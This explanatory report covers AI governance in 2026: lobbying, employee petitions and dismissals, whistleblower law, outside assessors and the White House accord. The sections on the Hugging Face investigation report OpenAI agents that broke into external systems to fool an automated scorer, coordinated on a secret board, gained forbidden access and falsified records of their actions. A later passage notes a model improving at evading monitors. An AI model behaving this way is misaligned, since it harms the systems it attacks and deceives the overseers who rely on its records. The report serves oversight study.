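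For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, Stanton reports. A waiting period would delay the next model by less than the length of the wait, because staff could keep working with the previous model. Its effect would depend on how much better the new model was at research, and on who decided that it was "much stronger". A company might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, unless the law counted them together.

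Legislators had not turned the plan into law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, so they would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Amodei can therefore support a strict law now with few immediate consequences. A better test will come when a bill has a real chance of passing and Anthropic has to say which amendments it wants.

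### Weaker rules, or rules that keep rivals out

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks's side fears that the leading AI companies want rules strict enough to keep competitors out. Safety advocates also use the term, but they mostly fear that companies will weaken the rules for themselves.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly worried that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These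 counts don't measure how much each method changed the law, and the interviews took place before the largest fights over AI bills.

Both the leaked draft and the history of SB 1047 fit the experts' worry about weak rules. The draft is a good example of agenda-setting, because congressional staff who started from it would have discussed how to petition a court, not whether a regulator should license models. Withholding research can have a similar effect, since a legislator may never think of writing a bill about job losses if a company does not publish its finding about them.

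The argument that large AI companies could use regulation to shut out rivals usually starts from fixed costs. If tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract this kind of self-interested lobbying even if nobody was corrupt. It also expects pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, so AI companies might not be the only ones trying to capture the regulator.

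Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would also hurt the leading company most, because a company catching up is less likely to have a model much stronger than anything before it. A general limit on the industry's pace is more suspicious, because if every company had to improve at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead. Anthropic had one of the strongest models on the market when Amodei proposed the limit. He also wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), which would hold back Chinese competitors.

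Amodei says he read economic research on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that capture does happen in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. He admits that Anthropic has biases. But he asks advocates not to assume that every disagreement comes from its commercial interests, because the company knows from experience how rules affect the training and release of models. This is a fair request, but legislators can accept the company's facts without adopting its wording. They can ask a competitor, an outside assessor and a safety group to comment on the same clause, and publish all the replies.

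Both complaints can apply to the same law. A large company might want audits too expensive for a startup but too lax to find anything wrong with its own models. The best evidence against both complaints would be a company supporting a rule that was costly for itself, exempted smaller firms, and let states pass stricter laws. Anthropic's position in Massachusetts is closer to this than its October draft was.

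### When companies slow down together

Asking for a slowdown can also create legal trouble. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Like any other limit on output, such an agreement could make customers pay more or wait longer for better products.

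In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who accuse companies of colluding in violation of antitrust law must give facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel behavior is not enough. Public statements by several chief executives that AI should slow down are therefore weak evidence of collusion by themselves. A private deal between companies to delay training would be much riskier legally, even with good motives. In 1978 the Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

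Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect an agreement to delay a dangerous training run, but companies might also use it to discuss prices or agree not to compete for each other's customers.

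Companies have much more freedom when they ask the government to act. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors may generally lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. Policy staff who want the whole industry to slow down therefore have a legal reason to seek a statute, since a company required by law to wait does not need an agreement with its rivals.

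## What petitions, resignations and dismissals achieve

Employees who think their company is lobbying for the wrong laws, or building models too fast, can object or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and asked when each makes a failing organization improve.

Hirschman described how the Nigerian railway stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, while public money covered its losses. Similarly, if the most worried employees at a well-funded frontier developer resign, the company can lose its best internal critics and still have the money to hire replacements.

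Exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone whose departure would hurt. When an organization's failures harm everyone, people who resign still live with the harm, which gives them a reason to keep objecting from outside. People who stay may feel they have to prevent something worse, and Hirschman expected this feeling to grow as the organization deteriorated. He had in mind American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Joe Benton gives a very similar description of safety researchers who feel trapped in their jobs.

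If Hirschman is right, staff pressure should work best when the people who might leave are hard to replace, many others object, and outsiders are listening. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that a few researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. Their resignations were not enough to stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause eight days after that report.

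### A petition that employers supported

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this kind of development, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

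thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count from that evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Senior people also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive, which may be one reason the share was highest there. Anthropic also tends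 to attract people who already worry about AI.

The petition is a poor test of whether staff can change a company's position, because the two companies with the most signatories had taken positions similar to the petition's weeks earlier. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The following week, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

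The petition did give legislators new information. Hundreds of scientists at competing companies signed it, including some whose employers had not endorsed the statement. That made it harder to dismiss than the companies' June statements, which legislators could have taken for marketing or for an attempt by two leaders to hold back their rivals. The signatories also said publicly that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone, which supports the case for a law.

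To get so many signatures, the organizers had to write cautiously. thezvi admired the wording because people could sign even if they disagreed about how bad the dangers were or whether a slowdown was needed yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the petition was too soft. It began by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed", which Soares considered a very mild way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilization. A legislator who read only the petition might not realize how frightened some of the signatories were.

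*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories (about 24%) were anonymous. Some may have feared online abuse more than they feared their managers. But if almost a quarter withheld their names from a statement that several of their employers' leaders had signed, a petition against those leaders would probably attract fewer names.

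### Coxon's resignation

After three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced on September 7 that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

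Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' shares vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from making Anthropic look more valuable. This counters the common suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what pressure to race would do later, and about models becoming harder to monitor. His resignation is therefore evidence of what someone close to the work believed about the race, not of a particular failure at Anthropic.

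Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models' internal processing, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

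Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' public support were more persuasive together. Anthropic could have said that Coxon was too new to know the company well, but it could hardly say that about Hubinger. Hubinger and Marks might have had a much smaller audience if Coxon had not just quit. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days. Anthropic could presumably replace someone who had been there for four months, so the resignation's influence came more from outside attention and his colleagues' support than from the loss of an employee.

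### What moved the chief executives

On September 12, five days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. News reports, including The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), mentioned Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call together, but a longer timeline makes it less obvious that one caused the other.

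| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |
| The following week | OpenAI calls for an international body that could slow development |
| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| By September 6 | Pachocki says he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace |
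| September 7 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agree |

In June the leaders wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and in September they wanted to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face explains much of this change at OpenAI. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said soon afterward that the world might have to pace AI so that society could adapt. Pachocki went further before Coxon resigned, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

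Amodei had his own reasons to call for a slowdown. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Politicians were also adding pressure, and Hajdari (2026) connected Coxon's exit with a summer of containment failures and a new push in Congress to ban superintelligence. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had to persuade investors and regulators that it took the danger seriously.

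Coxon may still have influenced when Amodei spoke and how strongly. Senior staff were publicly agreeing that their technology might kill everyone, so silence from the chief executive would have looked strange. But Altman and Musk answered Amodei within hours, so his post explains their statements more directly than Coxon's does. Drafts of Amodei's post would be the best evidence of Coxon's influence. If Amodei had written most of it before September 7, Coxon changed little more than the timing.

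Even if staff did persuade the leaders to call for a slowdown, the companies still had to carry it out. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting the agreement into practice was harder than reaching it. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks before Altman endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic did not announce its six-week delay in pretraining until the end of November.

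### Brockman's donation

Greg Brockman's change of plan is a better test of staff influence because it concerned one decision that some employees had opposed. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had intended to give another $25 million to the political action committee Leading the Future, which some OpenAI researchers had openly criticized. Curi reported that Brockman had dropped the plan by the end of September.

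The researchers may well have changed Brockman's mind. He works with them every day, and it is much easier for him to stop donating than for OpenAI to redesign a model. But the donation had also become awkward because the public had turned against AI companies, OpenAI had begun to support some state bills, and a president who paid for campaigns against similar rules would have undermined the company's lobbyists. Curi's sources said executives were adapting to the political backlash as well as to their staff. Brockman did not take back what he had already given, so the employees at most stopped him from giving the committee more.

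### Who can make a company listen

Curi attributes the influence of top machine-learning researchers mainly to their scarcity. Companies need them to build better models, and in 2025 rivals offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Companies also let researchers say a good deal in public.

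Governance staff have much less of this kind of leverage. 80,000 Hours thinks their jobs are hard to fill, but a vacancy in a policy team does not usually delay a model, and might speed up its release if the person who left had been asking for more tests. Governance staff have more leverage at a company that needs a safety report or risk assessment before it can release a model, because someone has to write it. An employee who refuses to sign a misleading report can cause a delay, though a manager may find someone else to sign.

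Governance teams are also small. A threat to resign by all 20 members of a policy team would embarrass the company briefly, while the same threat from 200 of the people who train its models might cause it to miss a release. Governance staff have more influence outside the company, because they know what it promised and can explain to a journalist or legislator how it fell short. David Robinson's essay attracted attention partly because he had helped to write OpenAI's safety rules.

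A governance researcher can try to influence a company through the scientists it is afraid to lose. For example, a researcher who follows legislation can show those scientists what a political committee is funding, or point out that a safety framework has quietly lost a requirement. Informing colleagues is therefore a useful part of the job. It is also risky, because the scientists may want something else, and being hard to replace would also help them if they threatened to leave in protest at strict safety rules.

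The scarcity of researchers may not last, either. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research. If AI takes over more of the work, companies will need fewer researchers and will worry less about threats to resign. Staff who want to use this leverage to slow automated AI research may have the most of it before that research is fully automated.

Some people in Washington think researchers already have too much influence. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that nobody saw it as a leader on policy anymore. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and mentioning the voluntary safety accord it had just signed with the president.

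The complaint has some merit, because a lobbyist cannot negotiate well if colleagues may publicly reject the result. Such a rejection could wreck a good safety agreement as easily as a bad one. Researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But an administration that wants light regulation has its own reasons to dislike employees who push a company to accept more regulation. Someone who thinks OpenAI used to lobby for weak rules would also see less effective lobbying by the company as an improvement.

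### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had worked on that investigation and on cross-company commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

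OpenAI said it had dismissed the safety researchers after "a thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and did not say publicly what each person had done.

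The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

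On October 8 the dismissed researchers published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, which had published an article about them on September 1. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They urged OpenAI to ensure its models can still be monitored and to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what assessors could see.

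Neither account is complete enough to show who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect security details and its employees' privacy, and people can break a confidentiality rule with the best intentions. But a company can also find a real violation and punish it severely because the employee has become inconvenient. About a month before he lost his job, Korbak said publicly that he was "deeply worried" about Astra. To judge whether this affected OpenAI's decision, an independent reviewer would need to read the investigation and compare it with how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

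OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, said he had received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again (thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In both disputes, the company and the employees disagreed about whether the problem was what the employees had said or how they had handled information.

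The letter warned that the abrupt dismissals were making the remaining staff afraid to speak. This can happen even if OpenAI was right about all three people. If employees cannot tell what conduct led to the dismissals, cautious ones will avoid anything that might have, including frank conversations with outside assessors. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling its staff, without naming anyone, which kinds of disclosure it had punished and which it still allowed.

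Later events only partly fit the warning. OpenAI kept publishing about the problem Korbak had raised, and its November safety report for GPT-6.2 included tests in which the model got better at evading monitors. But the company approved that report before publishing it, and the letter was about whether individuals would still say things the company had not approved. Fewer public complaints would not be good evidence that the warning was right, because employees also complain less when they have less to complain about.

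### What protects people who speak

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* describes employees' objections to these terms. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from them and said it would not take back vested shares.

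In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, six of them anonymously. It asked companies to promise not to forbid criticism about risk and to support "a culture of open criticism", according to The Hill. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

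Members of Congress were not satisfied, and U.S. senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about its whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

Ending the non-disparagement terms made it safer to criticize OpenAI after leaving, but employees still had to keep company information confidential, and OpenAI could still dismiss them. Employees need a law to protect them from dismissal. Several laws apply, but each covers only certain employees, certain subjects and certain people they tell.

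| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who supervise them or can investigate |
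| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected violation of the law | Government agencies, or people in the company who supervise them or can investigate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies listed on the stock market | Fraud against shareholders and some other kinds of fraud | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Possible violations of securities law | The commission |

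SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Employees who think a company has punished them for reporting can sue. If they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This high standard would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where each side gives a different reason for a dismissal.

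But the law might not have helped the people who made news in 2026. SB 53 probably doesn't cover Coxon, both because he trained models and because he addressed the public. Korbak's safety work might qualify him for protection if he told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. By its terms, the law would not protect him for telling METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. Signing a petition is not a protected report either.

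After Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, an employee who reported that it had deceived shareholders about a serious safety problem could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, a federal securities law. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares. An employee who believes a company is taking an enormous risk but being honest about it has nothing to report under securities law, because the company is not committing fraud. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to address this. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no other law.

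SB 53 protects people who test for dangerous abilities better than it protects most star researchers, who could more easily threaten to leave. A lobbyist who learns that the company is misleading a legislator probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires showing a reasonable belief that the company is breaking a rule. California could help both star researchers and lobbyists by protecting anyone at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger, and by letting them also report to approved outside assessors.

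## What outside assessors add

Letting employees take a warning to outside assessors helps only if the assessors can check whether it is true, which requires access to the company's models, records and staff. Other risky industries have spent decades working out who should do such checks.

### Three lines of defense

Many banks divide risk control into "three lines of defense". Suppose a bank limits how much a trader may lose in a day. The trader is the first line and has to stay within the limit. Risk managers, the second line, set the limit and watch the trader's positions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the risk managers notice breaches and act on them. The internal auditors work for the bank but report to its board, so the managers they criticize cannot easily suppress their findings. An external auditor then gives an opinion that shareholders and regulators can use.

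Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at GovAI, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also first circulated in 2023, he argued that the companies should add the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers a contact outside their own management. He thought this might not be enough, but saw no reason to skip such an obvious first step.

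Frontier developers have built much more of the second line than of the third. Most governance staff belong to the second line, including the people who write thresholds, judge test results and advise on releases. OpenAI and Anthropic also have outsiders or board members who oversee management. The companies' publications show less evidence of internal audit of catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European code of practice are expected to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that their safety processes are adequate. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised regular internal reviews of whether staff had followed the policy, and an outside review about once a year that would cover procedure but not whether the company's judgments were right.

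Banks had all these lines before the 2008 financial crisis, so a company can have them all and still ignore its auditors. But the framework helps explain what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

During a cybersecurity test that month, about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

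The researchers had unusually good access to evidence. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. But they could not use the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

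OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It found these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have relied on less than a quarter of the final evidence.

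OpenAI's employees were essential to the work. Nine researchers answered METR's questions in some depth, and others collected data during a very busy period. METR's main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed weeks after the report came out. METR also relied on OpenAI's word for some facts, including that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It agreed to these main terms:

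- METR would answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed.
- The investigation would stop at July 13, although the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure over the next six days.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

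METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what METR disclosed in the report. But OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. METR admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgment calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

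### What METR found and what it could not check

METR's report mainly added to what the public knew about the agents' motives. OpenAI had revealed on August 5 that the agents used a secret message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on it and concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack, but also explained that many agents already had an answer and were worried about the scorer. The two accounts therefore overlap but differ in emphasis.

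METR also found that the agents had falsified records of their own actions, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. This matters for oversight because monitors and investigators rely on those records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. METR did not print the prompt either, but it reported that the instructions clearly ruled out the shortcuts the agents were looking for.

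OpenAI itself disclosed the most important facts about its governance. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On July 5, other staff opened a security investigation into a related problem, but its leaders did not know about the message board, and OpenAI soon restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

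Internal audit is meant to catch this kind of failure before it does damage. An auditor could have sampled earlier alerts and traced each one from the person who first noticed it to the person with the authority to stop a test. This requires patience and access to company records more than machine learning expertise. Under its terms, METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not test that claim, though OpenAI had brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

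METR had wanted a broader inquiry. The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a post proposing to also examine how such behavior arises in training and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What changed afterwards

Besides the wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule for serious alerts, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may let a stopped run restart. METR probably deserves little credit for these changes, because OpenAI had begun many of them before the report came out. But METR did help OpenAI understand the attack. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

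The investigation may have done more to improve later assessors' access. After Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

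The table compares METR's investigation with two of the new agreements.

| | METR, on the July attack | Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not the main model | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | At first, selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
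| What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | Any non-public information, apart from the scope and terms | Results on models used only inside OpenAI. It can also request redaction of other non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavorable |

These agreements improve on the July terms. Apollo's team is larger and stays longer. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its complete findings. Transluce can therefore do part of an internal auditor's job by telling the board things that management might not have passed on.

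The public will learn less than the assessors do. Transluce could not publish its results on a model used only inside OpenAI, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, but a worried employee's account may be the only early evidence of a problem. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

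Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make models safer, but a company that helps build a safeguard is badly placed to judge it.

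### The White House timetable

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is close to the model Schuett borrowed from banking. It originally had no dates. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

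| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

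All of this is voluntary. Each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. The companies have to announce their roadmaps, but nothing on the list requires them to publish what the auditor finds. There is also no date by which the auditor must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have their own minimum standards. A safety auditor who starts in January may have to wait for the client to write the rules. The auditor could then approve a company that had set itself easy ones, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote.

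The new internal teams could become a second or third line of defense. A team that reports to the head of safety, whose work it is supposed to monitor, belongs to the second line, which most of these companies already have. If it reports to the board committee instead, it could be the internal audit team that Schuett wanted. The companies can choose either arrangement under the deadline, and governance staff could influence that choice in December.

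OpenAI says its embedded assessments meet its commitments under the accord. If Transluce finishes on schedule in mid-January, the Safety and Security Committee could have Transluce's findings before the January 31 deadline for a board meeting. But Transluce is examining only OpenAI's alignment tests, so the committee would still need other evidence that the company had complied.

Officials could make the accord stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. An auditing law, such as the California bill that OpenAI endorsed late, could also specify who is qualified to audit and what auditors must publish.

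*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, including Schuett, 2025) sets out what such rules would have to cover: who should review a company's compliance with its own framework, what information the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when to hold reviews. Under the accord's deadlines, companies decide almost all of this themselves. For example, the deadlines give an auditor who finds a serious violation on January 15 no power to delay a release on January 16.

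### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a client's fees have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, who earned more for accuracy in the second year, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

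Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, which is direct evidence that a better outside check can change what a company does. But measuring emissions is much easier than judging whether an AI model is deceptive, and the factories faced a regulator that could punish them.

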